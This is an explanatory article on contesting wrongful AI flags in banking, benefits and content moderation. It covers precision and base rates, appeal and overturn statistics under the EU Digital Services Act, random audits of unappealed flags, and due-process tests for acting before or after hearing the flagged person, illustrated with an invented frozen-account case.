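# How people wrongly flagged by AI can contest the judgment and have it put right

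## What a wrongful flag is and what it means to contest one

Banks, online platforms, shops and public agencies use automated systems to flag people, accounts and transactions that show signs of fraud, abuse or rule-breaking. Some flagged people have done none of these things. A flag on one of them is called a false positive, and they can lose a bank account, an online profile or a benefit payment because of it. Contesting a flag means challenging it as wrong, with some real prospect that whoever made the decision will change it.

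### From a bank transfer to a shared blacklist

In an invented case, a piano tuner named Owen Tranter sells his old van to a stranger for £6,400. The money arrives on a Friday afternoon. That evening he sends £6,000 of it to a letting agent as the deposit and first rent on a workshop. By Saturday morning his bank has frozen his account.

The bank already held data about him: the size and timing of both payments, his usual balance, and that he had dealt with neither party before. It fed these to a classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into classes, here "suspect" and "not suspect". The classifier produced a score of 0.83, meaning an estimated 83% probability that Owen was passing on stolen money. (Stolen money being passed on tends to come in from one stranger and go straight out to another.) The bank had set its threshold, the score above which it treats a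 customer as suspect, at 0.80, so the system raised a flag, which triggered an action, in his case the freeze. The bank then entered a marker under his name in a shared blacklist, a database through which one organisation's flags reach others. On Tuesday a second bank turned him down for a new account.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, put the middle of this chain into one line. A decision maker flags someone when

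p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the facts about the person as recorded, p̂ for the model's estimate of the probability given those facts, and τ for the threshold. They write about loans and exam cheating, not frozen accounts, but the line fits Owen just as well, and it shows where to look for mistakes. The recorded facts x̃ may differ from the true ones. The estimate p̂ may differ from the true probability. And τ is a choice about how many mistakes to put up with. Suppose the records and the model were both perfect: of a hundred customers with Owen's score, about 17 would still be innocent. (Across all flagged customers, the share also depends on how common real offenders are among the people screened.) A false positive doesn't require a malfunction.

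This is why Freiesleben and colleagues use two standards of correctness. A decision is "epistemically" correct if it follows from the true facts, the true probability and the chosen threshold. It is "normatively" correct if it matches what the person actually did. The freeze on Owen's account might meet the epistemic standard, but it fails the normative one. They argue that failing either standard gives the decision maker a reason, by its own aims, to reverse the decision, since a bank that wants to freeze only criminals' accounts has failed to do so here. That seems right, and it means the bank can't defend the freeze by replying that the system worked as designed.

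### Three ways a flag can be wrong

The simplest kind of wrongful flag rests on false facts. Suppose the bank's file on Owen includes two old fraud reports about a different O. Tranter. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a bank that refuses a mortgage because the applicant's ratio of debt to income is too high, when the ratio rests on a clerical error or out-of-date records. The remedy they propose takes little effort: show people the record, ask whether it is right, and run the case again if it isn't. Such errors are also the easiest to prove, provided the flagged person learns what the file contains.

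Often, though, every entry is true but the conclusion is false. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue and rates a vegan patient as high-risk. The pattern behind the prediction is sound enough, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which people tend to have too much iron, so the pattern doesn't fit him. He accepts that the model is generally accurate, so if it is right 95% of the time, he has to show that his case is probably among the 5% it gets wrong.

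Owen is in the same position, with easier evidence: a receipt for the van and a lease for the workshop. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, meaning facts outside the model's inputs that would reverse the decision if someone took them into account. Another example is the drafts and version history of a student whose professor suspects cheating. The classifier doesn't use receipts or leases, so it will score Owen 0.83 again if his case is rerun.

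Disagreement between models can also be a sign of misinterpretation. Say the bank trains ten models that perform equally well and differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and three of them don't flag Owen. Whichever answer the facts warrant, at least three of the ten models are wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use the share of models in the minority, here 30%, as an estimated lower bound on the chance that the decision misjudges the facts. The bound depends on the recorded facts being accurate and on the bank having no good reason to prefer the model it picked.

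A flag can also be wrongful because the rule behind it is bad, even if it was applied correctly. Suppose the bank freezes any account that receives more than £5,000 from a new payer and forwards most of it within a day. Owen did that. The bank has the facts right and has read them correctly, but its rule catches people who sell a van and then pay a deposit. A rule can be bad, too, because of what it takes into account. Huang and Grote argue that a person has grounds to demand reversal if changing their race alone would have changed the outcome, even if another factor weighed more heavily. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly set disputes about rules aside. They hold decision makers to their own principles and take the threshold as given, though they grant that someone could challenge a threshold for allowing too many false accusations. Bad rules are probably the hardest thing for one person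 to challenge, because a reviewer whose job is to check whether staff followed the rule will find that they did.

People who imagine themselves flagged do some of this sorting unprompted. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who let out their homes. Each saw a fictional letter in which the city warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 for illegal holiday letting, after an AI system had helped to pick out the property. (Amsterdam had designed such a system but, as of January 2024, had not put it to use.) The interviewees considered three possibilities: they had broken the rule, they had let the home with a licence, or they had not let it at all. Some began to question the system beyond its output, but only in the last situation, because it would be difficult to prove their innocence. Unlike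 a host with a licence, someone who never let the home has no document to send in.

### Contesting, and what it is easy to confuse it with

Huang and Grote define contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review but not necessarily to win it. This definition is too narrow for Owen, who could hold perfect evidence and have nobody to send it to. In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons, Velloso and Miller hold that contestability also requires ways to challenge a decision and processes for reviewing it. In this wider sense, a decision system is contestable when it lets an affected person challenge a decision as wrong and get it changed if it is.

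Suppose the bank writes to Owen that the speed of the outgoing payment added most to his score. He now has an explanation, but his account is still frozen. An explanation can help him challenge the decision, and the lack of one can decide a case. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how the Houston school district used a statistical rating to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union won in court because the company behind the rating treated its method as a trade secret, which left them with too little information to challenge the result meaningfully. Even when an explanation is available, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the standard methods for explaining a model can show at most that there is an error somewhere near a person's case, not that the decision in that case is wrong.

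The bank might instead advise Owen to leave large incoming payments alone for a couple of days in future. That is recourse: steps a person can take to get a better result next time, with the first decision taken as correct. Huang and Grote put the difference as one of direction, since recourse aims at a future decision and contestability at a past one. The relationship changes too. Someone who seeks recourse cooperates with the bank, while someone who contests is its adversary, and the bank may prefer that its error stay hidden. Even the useful facts differ. For recourse, people need to hear about things they can change, such as how fast they move money. To show discrimination they need to hear about things they mostly can't, such as race or age. (Usage is messy here. In law, recourse often means righting a wrong, and some researchers count it as one form of contestability.)

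Perhaps an analyst looked at Owen's score on Friday night and clicked "confirm". That is human oversight, but Owen had no part in it. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends judging a person's involvement by aspects such as authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An analyst could do well on all of these and still never learn about the van. The flagged person starts a challenge and brings to it what they know. Similarly, *Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) argues that the right to contest in European data protection law is more than a right to human intervention or a generic objection to the outcome.

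Suppose Owen wins and the bank unfreezes his account on the ninth day. By then the letting agent has given the workshop to someone else, and the marker is still in the blacklist. Redress covers everything an organisation does to repair a wrong decision, including reversal, corrected records and compensation. A bank can be quite good at reversing freezes and still leave its customers to deal with the other consequences on their own. A few of the people Yurrita and colleagues interviewed wanted compensation for the time and effort it would take to contest a false positive.

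### How the idea developed

Contestability began as a design aim for expert tools in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. *Conceptualising Contestability*, by Lyons and colleagues, recounts that Hirsch and colleagues proposed it in 2017 while developing a system that evaluates psychotherapists' work. The therapists were both its expert users and the people it assessed, and the worry was that someone might use the output as a "blunt assessment tool". Hirsch and colleagues recommended accuracy testing, traceable results, training, and continued monitoring. *Designing for Contestation*, also by Lyons and colleagues, distinguishes between experts exploring and correcting a tool and people appealing its decisions. Someone in Owen's position needs a way to appeal, since he will never see the interface.

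Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, applied the idea to solely automated decisions, those made without meaningful human involvement. He argued that such decisions can respect people's rights only if every stage of a system's life, from design onwards, is required to include means of contesting them. He called this contestability by design. In his view, users and third parties must at least be able to seek human intervention effectively. Owen's bank would have had to decide before launch how a customer submits a receipt and who has the power to act on it. Almada also warned that the human who intervenes may introduce their own biases.

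In the same year, the Australian government proposed contestability as one of eight principles for ethical AI. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 public submissions that touched on contestability and found no consensus on what it is. The submissions did agree that its purpose is to protect individuals and that it requires the same processes as contesting a human decision.

Alfrink and colleagues gathered the scattered proposals into a framework in 2022, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes and then criticises. Five of its elements are features of a system:

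- built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour
- interactive control over automated decisions, for instance a way for bank staff to override a score
- explanations of the system's behaviour
- requests for human review and intervention
- tools with which affected people or outsiders can scrutinise the system

The other six are practices of the people who build and run the system. They take precautions before launch and develop the system "agonistically", letting people with opposing interests argue over its design early on. They also assure its quality during development and again after deployment, reduce the risks around it (by training users, for example), and submit to third-party oversight.

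Yurrita and colleagues object that the framework rests on theoretical claims, with little evidence about which elements flagged people need. The 2025 article credits Alfrink and colleagues with looking beyond technical features, but argues that work of this kind still focuses on the system and its designer and neglects why people contest. Some people want the system to work better, while others object in principle to a machine judging human conduct. A designer who sees challenges as a way to improve the product is unlikely to consider scrapping it, even though that may be the best outcome for the people affected.

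The article's argument is conceptual, but there is some evidence that motives do vary in this way. Most of Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees wanted to clear up their own case first and thought that challenging the system itself would be more feasible as a group. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 real disputes and found that people contested single outputs, a system's design, the setting in which an institution used it and even its environmental impact. Institutions sometimes gave way and sometimes denied responsibility, played down the harm or restricted the routes for complaint, and successes were often partial or reversible. Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their findings may not apply well to an ordinary frozen account. The complaint about motives still applies there, because an appeal form good enough to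 give Owen everything he wants would not help a customer who thinks the bank's rule is indefensible.

### The parts of a working system

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) offers a practical test: can an affected person see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms? Lyons and colleagues draw a similar but longer list from Australian administrative law, under which people challenge government decisions. With the marker in the blacklist added, the parts that Owen needs are these:

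1. Figures on how often the bank's flags are wrong, and on what happens to the people who appeal.
2. A chance to be heard, before the freeze or soon after it.
3. A statement of reasons, the notice that tells him what the bank decided, on what facts and under which rule.
4. A legal right to that explanation and to a challenge, in case the bank would rather not bother.
5. A review by someone who can look at the receipt and reach a different answer. (People who lose a social media account need the same from the platform.)
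6. Correction of the marker, at the blacklist and at every bank that relied on it.
7. Redress for the harm that reversal doesn't undo, such as the lost workshop.

Many of the same needs arise when the accusation comes from outside the AI system. An AI agent may receive a third-party accusation and act on it before anyone has heard from the accused. A third-party accusation is a claim of wrongdoing about someone who is neither the agent's user nor its operator.

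## How often flags are wrong and what appeal figures can show

Suppose Owen's bank tells him that its system catches 95% of offenders and flags only one in every thousand innocent customers. He can't work out from these figures what share of flagged people are innocent. To do that, he needs the system's precision, which is the share of flagged people who are offenders. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all the people screened who are offenders, and the bank hasn't told him that.

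### Working out the precision

Call the base rate b, the detection rate d (the share of offenders the system flags) and the false-positive rate f (the share of innocent people it flags). Of everyone screened, a share b × d are offenders with a flag, and a share (1 − b) × f are innocent people with a flag. So

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If 0.1% of a service's 10 million accounts belong to offenders, there are 10,000 offenders and 9,990,000 innocent people. An AI system that detects 95% of the offenders flags 9,500 of them correctly. If it also flags 0.1% of the innocent people, it makes 9,990 wrong flags. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 9,500 out of 19,490, or about 49%, so a flagged person is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

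This happens because innocent people outnumber offenders by 999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces as many flags as near-perfect detection among the offenders. If 1% of accounts belonged to offenders, the same system would have a precision of 91%, and at 0.01% it would be 9%. A vendor who tested it on a file in which half the cases were fraud would measure a precision of 99.9%, and could truthfully quote that figure to a bank where very few customers are fraudsters.

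Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is even less helpful. In the example it is 99.9%, because it includes the 9.98 million innocent people whom the system left alone. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a study of content moderation, notes that a very accurate service will still make thousands or millions of wrong decisions if it handles enough content. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported that its automated moderation had an accuracy of 100% but a precision of 96%.

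### The same flags after appeals

In practice nobody hands the service a list of who is innocent. It sees 19,490 flags, and then it sees who complains.

Suppose that 20% of the innocent people flagged appeal and 5% of the offenders do. That makes 1,998 appeals from innocent people and 475 from offenders. If reviewers grant 80% of the appeals from innocent people and 10% of those from offenders, they reverse about 1,646 of the 2,473 appealed flags, an overturn rate of 67%.

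The true share of wrong flags is 51%, and the appeal system has cleared 16% of the innocent people flagged. An outsider might instead conclude that two thirds of the flags were wrong, or that the appeal system is good at clearing people. The other 84% of the innocent, some 8,400 people, are still flagged. Most of them never appealed, but about 400 did and lost. Those 400 are nearly half of everyone whose appeal failed, so a failed appeal is poor evidence of guilt here.

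The overturn rate depends heavily on who turns up. Keep the flags and the reviewers exactly as they are, and change only how hard it is to appeal:

| Appeal procedure | Innocent who appeal | Guilty who appeal | Overturn rate | Innocent still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demands documents | 10% | 1% | 74% | 92% |
| As in the example | 20% | 5% | 67% | 84% |
| One click | 60% | 50% | 49% | 52% |

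The procedure that discourages the most appeals has the highest overturn rate and leaves the most innocent people flagged. The percentages are invented, and a real procedure might deter the innocent more than the guilty. A falling overturn rate could mean that the flags have become more accurate or that the service has made it easier to appeal.

### The 30% in the European Union

The largest set of real appeal figures comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law that gives users a right to contest a platform's moderation decisions with the platform itself. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had contested 165 million decisions this way by February 2026, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. The 30% is a share of the contested decisions, and users contested very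 few, so it doesn't support the conclusion in Heise's *50 million times right*, a German press report, that a significant portion of what the systems flag is legitimate content.

The Commission's announcement doesn't give the total number of decisions, so the share that users contested has to be estimated. Platforms must send a record of each decision to the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, whose front page has shown 3.8 billion decisions for the preceding 180 days, 43% of them fully automated. Heise gave a similar number, 3.6 billion, as the total for the whole archive, but the front page covers only six months. At that rate, two years of decisions come to roughly 15 billion. The pace was no slower at the start, since EPIC (2024), a US privacy group, reported nearly 3.5 billion decisions by 1 February 2024, little more than four months after the database opened. If the total was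 15 billion, users contested about 1.1% of all decisions and got about 0.3% of all decisions reversed.

Even this total should be read with care. *EU DSA — Statements of Reasons*, a site that re-aggregates the data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the database, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of product listings in some months. Some social platforms seem to leave out most of their decisions. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported about 30 million actions taken against user content on its own initiative under its own rules, but sent the database only 170,000 records of them. The contested share on social media is probably higher than 1%. The 15.4 million complaints TikTok received in the second half of 2025 equal about 6% of the 259 million actions of this kind that it reported.

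A 30% overturn rate is compatible with almost any error rate. If two platforms each make a million flags and have the same reviewers as before, they can reach that rate in very different ways. On the first platform, 2% of the flags are wrong, and 20% of the innocent and 1% of the guilty appeal. On the second, half the flags are wrong, but only 5% of the innocent appeal, against 12.5% of the guilty, perhaps because spammers appeal in bulk. Both platforms reverse about 30% of appeals, but the first leaves 16,800 innocent people flagged and the second leaves 480,000.

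Figures from real platforms give some reason to think that this happens in practice. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a compilation of the platforms' own reports, describes the reversal rate as the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate" that the act provides. For the second half of 2025, it lists a rate of 46.2% for TikTok and 9.6% for YouTube, which would mean that TikTok makes far more mistakes. Yet TikTok reported the higher precision for its automated moderation, 97.6% against 86.4% for YouTube's user content, according to Trujillo and colleagues. If YouTube's precision held for all its 30 million actions, about 4 million were wrong, but fewer than 700,000 complaints led to a reversal.

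Both precision figures are suspect, too. YouTube also reported that its systems caught only 0.15% of violating user content, which suggests it was measuring something odd. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* calls the accuracy indicators published under the act "essentially meaningless".

If most reversals are right, appeal figures still give a minimum number of errors, in this case tens of millions. They can also point to a change. Davy, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, describes how Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that Meta was blocking more innocent material than before, which seems right. Davy also concludes that nobody outside Meta could tell how much more.

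### Why people don't appeal

Some people never learn that there is anything to appeal, for example when a platform shows their posts to fewer people without telling them. Others know about the decision but not that they can contest it. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms, complained of platforms' weak efforts to inform users of their rights.

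The effort of appealing also puts people off. Few people would spend an evening appealing a deleted comment, though they might for a frozen bank account, so appeal rates from social media probably don't carry over to banks. The form can also be an obstacle. *AppealMod* (2023), a study of appeals to content moderators, cites earlier findings that most appeal systems leave no space for users to explain their behaviour, and that many users don't know what to say or how to persuade a moderator. That earlier work also proposed a structured form that makes clear what moderators will consider. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's mechanisms for challenging decisions didn't comply with the act, and RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) advises companies to make appealing simpler.

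Fear of complaining is harder to measure. A benefit claimant may worry that a complaint will invite a closer look at the rest of their file. Platform users face a more concrete risk, because the DSA provides for suspending people who repeatedly file "manifestly unfounded" complaints, which means the platform stops handling their complaints for a time. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them at YouTube. Many may have stopped spammers. But someone who wrongly lost several appeals over the same kind of post could plausibly be suspended too, and would then no longer appear in the appeal figures.

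Finally, people may not believe that appealing helps. *AppealMod* notes that many users ask for a human review in their appeals. That suggests they doubt a human will otherwise look, and others with the same doubt presumably don't appeal at all. Hardly anyone persists after a refusal. Outside dispute bodies received about one submission for every 3,000 internal complaints decided, so the high success rates there come from an even more selected group.

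There is little direct evidence on who drops out. Davy says that people and groups vary considerably in how likely they are to appeal, but the published totals don't break down flagged people by age, income or language skills. An innocent person with no document to send, like the hosts in Yurrita and colleagues' interviews who imagined never having let their home, may give up sooner than an offender with a forged one.

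### Checking the flags that nobody contested

A platform can find the hidden errors by drawing a random sample of the unappealed flags and having people investigate each one. Davy compares the problem to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, the crimes that nobody reports. Criminologists have to estimate that figure from surveys of victims, but a platform has an easier job because it can sample directly from its record of all the activity.

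In the example, 17,017 flagged people didn't appeal. Suppose the service picks 400 of them at random and investigators find that 188, or 47%, are innocent. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the service can estimate that between 7,200 and 8,800 of the unappealed flags are wrong. (The true number is 7,992.) It should also recheck the 827 failed appeals, which include another 400 innocent people. With the flags it has already reversed, the total comes to about 10,000 wrong flags out of 19,490, which is close to the true number. The service could not have worked this out from the overturn rate.

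The sample has to be random, because auditors who choose cases that drew press attention, or those with the lowest scores, reintroduce the selection bias they were trying to avoid. But it doesn't have to be large. Estimating an error rate of about 2.4% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 3,600 cases, and that number is practically the same for a hundred thousand flags as for hundreds of millions. A platform that wants that margin for each of the EU's 24 official languages needs about 86,000 cases, which is still a small fraction of what it moderates.

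A good average accuracy figure can hide bad results for speakers of a less common language. The DSA requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. Pinterest gave no breakdown, and three others reported by country instead.

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that many platforms don't clearly explain how they compile their statistics. Social Media Today quotes TikTok as saying that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". If that meant only that no reviewer had reversed them, every unappealed error would count as a correct decision. The service in the example could use the same method to report a precision of 92% instead of 49%.

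TikTok's other numbers don't show how it arrived at its 97.6% accuracy figure for automated decisions. After complaints, it reversed about 7.1 million decisions in the half-year, or 2.8% of the actions in its report. The remaining 97.2% is close to the published figure, which may mean that TikTok counted every decision it didn't reverse as correct. The match may also be a coincidence, and the 97.6% covers only automated decisions. But if that figure came from a random audit and held for all 259 million actions, TikTok would have made about 6.2 million errors, fewer than the 7.1 million decisions it reversed. So if the figure did come from an audit, either TikTok's non-automated decisions were much less accurate, or it reversed many correct decisions, or the counts cover different things.

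Outsiders can't run the audit themselves because the records they can get contain only metadata. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 1.58 billion moderation actions, and Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million. A researcher using these records can see that a platform removed a video for breaking its terms, but not the video itself.

In 2019, a group of experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall (another name for the detection rate), and warned against using reversals on appeal as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures. Davy points out that the company was already using them internally, and suggests that regulators could now obtain them through the largest platforms' risk reports or the act's provisions on data access for researchers.

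### When the auditors don't know either

Facebook's objection has some merit, though it was a poor reason to publish nothing. An auditor checking a removed post has the post and the platform's rules, and mostly has to decide whether the post breaks them. Checking Owen's account is harder because the auditor has to find out whether he was passing on stolen money, and the receipt for the van is in his kitchen drawer, not in the bank's file. His flag looks correct from the file alone, so an audit of a thousand such files would mostly reproduce the classifier's results. A matching marker in a shared blacklist would add little evidence, because it might be a copy of the same flag.

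The auditors therefore need to contact the people in the sample, ask for their side and make it easy to answer. Some people still won't reply, and some cases will stay open whatever evidence people send. If the auditors find 150 of 400 sampled flags clearly wrong and 170 clearly right, and can't decide the remaining 80, then between 37.5% and 57.5% of the flags are wrong, before allowing for sampling error. A larger sample won't narrow that range, because about a fifth of the new cases will be undecidable too. Counting every open case as a correct flag would give a single figure of 37.5%, but only by presuming that the people in those cases are guilty.

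Auditors also make mistakes, and these distort the results most when wrong flags are rare. Suppose 2.4% of flags are wrong and the auditors are as accurate as the reviewers in the example, recognising 80% of the wrong flags and mistakenly rejecting 10% of the right ones. They will report that 11.7% of flags are wrong, and most of the flags they reject will actually be right. A statistician can correct for this if the auditors' error rates are known, but measuring those rates requires a set of cases where the truth is known. Having two auditors check each case doesn't solve this, because both can make the same mistake if they work from the same incomplete file.

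An audit's result also depends on what question the auditors ask. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own terms, so an audit of those decisions mostly measures how faithfully a platform applies rules it wrote. A similar audit of Owen's bank would count his flag as correct if the bank had frozen his account under a rule against forwarding large payments within a day.

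## Whether to act before or after hearing the person

An audit months later can't help Owen's bank decide what to do on the night it raises the flag. If the bank asks about the money before freezing the account, a real money launderer could empty the account before replying. If it freezes the account first, an innocent man may lose his workshop before anyone looks at his receipt. The bank has to decide how much procedure the flag calls for and how much of it must come before the freeze.

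### The Supreme Court's three factors

The best-known test for whether a hearing must come first comes from a US dispute over disability benefits. A man named Eldridge had received them since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that he no longer seemed disabled. He disputed part of this in writing, but the payments stopped. He sued, arguing that the government owed him a full hearing first. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had ruled that New York City couldn't end welfare payments without first holding such a hearing.

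Justice Powell, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), wrote for the majority that Eldridge's hearing could come afterwards. He told courts to weigh three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure produces a wrong result, and how far a further safeguard would probably reduce it
3. the government's interest, including the money and staff that the further safeguard would take

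On the first factor, Powell reasoned that welfare recipients have barely enough to live on, while disability benefits don't depend on need and anyone who wins gets back pay. On the second, he argued that disability cases mostly depend on doctors' reports, which an official can assess on paper more easily than a witness's honesty. On the third, the majority expected that nearly everyone would demand a hearing if payments continued until it took place, and that the money would come out of a limited budget.

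Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that after the payments stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed. Back pay doesn't undo that, and getting a decision after a hearing took more than a year.

Before the cut-off, the agency had sent Eldridge its tentative conclusion, its reasons and an invitation to send more evidence, so the ruling is not permission to act first and listen later. Owen got none of this before his account froze. The second factor also helps to show what kind of hearing he needs. He has a receipt and a lease, so a quick written exchange would probably be enough. The hosts who imagined never having let their homes have nothing to send in, so a conversation would help them more.

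### A rule for timing

Powell's test lists what to weigh but doesn't provide a scale. For the narrower matter of timing, a simple rule is available. A service may act first when

p × D > (1 − p) × H

where p is the chance that the flag is right, D the harm an offender would do while the case waits, and H the harm that the interim measure would do to an innocent person. The left side is the expected cost of waiting and the right side the expected cost of acting.

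Posner (1986), a federal appeals judge, used an inequality of the same form in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* for preliminary injunctions, court orders that bind one side before the trial. A manufacturer of surgical staplers had cut off its distributor, which wanted the contract to stay in force until a court could rule. Posner offered the formula as an aid to analysis and warned that judges usually can't put numbers on its terms. He counted only irreparable harm, which a later payment wouldn't compensate for. The distributor also had to post a $5 million bond, from which the manufacturer could claim damages if the injunction proved wrong. Owen's bank posts no bond, and it makes the accusation, estimates p and carries out the freeze itself, so its calculation deserves more suspicion than a court's.

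In the earlier example, 49% of the service's flags were correct, so p = 0.49. With p this close to a half, the choice depends almost entirely on whether D is larger than H. Suppose a review takes 48 hours, during which an unstopped offender would steal £1,500. Holding payments for those 48 hours would cost an innocent customer £40 in late fees and inconvenience. Permanently deleting the account would cost the customer £5,000, because they would lose years of records and business contacts.

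| Measure | p × D | (1 − p) × H | Act first? | Lowest p that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour payment hold | £735 | £20 | Yes | 3% |
| Permanent deletion | £735 | £2,550 | No | 77% |

The last column is H / (H + D), the point at which the two sides are equal. This value differs too much between the two measures for one threshold to suit both. The 0.80 threshold that Owen's bank uses would be stricter than necessary for a short hold and only just high enough for deletion.

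Deletion is even harder to justify when the alternative is the hold. Once the hold has stopped the £1,500 from leaving, deleting the account during the same 48 hours prevents no further loss, but it adds £4,960 to the harm an innocent customer suffers. Only certainty of guilt would justify deletion before the review. It may be reasonable afterwards, because by then a reviewer has heard the customer and D covers everything the offender might do in future.

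The 3% is harder to accept. A service that held payments at that level would delay about 37 innocent people for every offender. Perhaps that's tolerable if each of them loses £40 once. But if the same people keep getting flagged, say because their names resemble an offender's, each suffers much more than £40 of harm, and calculating the harm as if every hold were a separate event leaves that out.

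The answer also depends on whose losses the service counts. A bank that has to refund fraud victims bears much of D and hardly any of H. If it counts only a tenth of the customer's £5,000, deletion passes the test at p = 0.49, since £735 is more than £255. (A platform whose users defraud strangers elsewhere may have the opposite bias.)

Meta has built a system that makes this kind of comparison automatically. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system predicts the abuse and the trouble for users that would follow each available action, then picks the best trade-off. The paper lists actions a platform might choose from, ranging from a warning or a puzzle that bots struggle to solve up to a permanent ban. In tests against automated data collection, the system cut abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with hand-written rules,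 and Meta's measures of ordinary use didn't get worse.

That is good evidence that a wider choice of measures can stop more abuse without doing more harm to innocent users, at least as far as the company measures that harm. When the team saw signs of over-enforcement on the mobile website, they added a new user metric, and the loss of users fell by 68%, so the system had presumably been driving away people it didn't count before.

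### Keeping the wait bearable

A service can't do much about D, but its choice of measure determines H. Before a review, it should therefore start with measures it can undo. A bank can release a held payment, but it can't easily retract a marker that ten other banks have already read. That is a reason to keep Owen's name out of the shared blacklist until someone has heard him.

If a platform does close an account, it should keep the contents until the deadline for appeal has passed. Otherwise a person who wins an appeal gets back an empty account. Deletion can also destroy evidence, such as Owen's messages with the man who bought the van.

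People need money to live on while a dispute is decided. *Goldberg* rested on this point, because cutting off welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Owen's bank could hold the disputed £6,400 and let him use any other money in the account for food and rent. This would protect as much of the suspect money as a full freeze.

Deadlines matter because H keeps growing after D has stopped. Once the suspect money is safe, freezing the account for another week protects little more of it, but during that week the letting agent stops waiting. Powell accepted that the possible length of a wrongful deprivation is an important factor, even though he upheld a system in which it lasted over a year. A hold could lapse unless the bank renews it and gives a reason, so that a backlog affects the bank as well as the customer.

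More serious measures also need faster review. In a first-come, first-served queue, a man who can't access his wages waits behind people who can't post comments for a week. It would make more sense to order the queue by how much another day's wait would harm an innocent person.

*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) takes a stricter view, arguing from *Goldberg* that when the state uses AI, the safeguards must come before the harm. This is persuasive for benefits, because an innocent claimant can lose their home after a month without money, while the state loses only a month's payment if the claimant is cheating. It would be a poor rule for payment fraud, where a victim's life savings can be gone within minutes.

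### Citron's case for technological due process

Even a well-timed hearing is of little use if it can't uncover the error. Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that hearings at US agencies had become ineffective in this way. She starts from the settled law that a government owes people notice and a chance to be heard when it takes away their benefits or freedom.

The next claim is that computers had become the primary decision makers in many programmes, and that programmers were changing the rules as they translated them into code. Colorado's benefits system, for example, applied income and asset limits to breast cancer patients on Medicaid, which broke state and federal law.

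Citron then argues that ordinary hearings don't catch such errors. Some systems ended benefits without notice, others kept no record of how they had reached a result, and hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right. An expert who analyzed the program could help, but she expects this to be ruled out as too expensive under the *Mathews* test. She thinks that is a miscalculation, because correcting the code also corrects every later case at almost no extra cost. Suppose an expert costs $30,000 and finds a fault that costs 5,000 people $300 each. The fee should be compared with their total loss of $1.5 million, not with one person's $300.

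Citron's last premise concerns whether victims could simply sue afterwards. The Supreme Court had accepted this for random, unforeseeable mistakes, such as prison guards losing a parcel. Citron replies that programming errors happen all the time, so an agency can plan for them. She concludes that courts should weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefits across all cases, and that agencies should test their software, keep audit trails, train hearing officers to doubt the computer, and require those officers to explain in detail why they relied on it.

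The point about costs is the most original part, and it is very strong for the Colorado error, where the same code wronged a whole group of patients. It is weaker for Owen, because his bank's program may have no bug. His receipt won't clear the next customer, so the bank has to pay for a fresh review each time. Still, a run of similar complaints can expose a common fault. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) describe contestability as a valuable way to discover systemic errors, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that agencies could evaluate and correct a few central AI systems more rigorously than they can a large human staff. For either to happen, someone has to collect the challenges and look for patterns.

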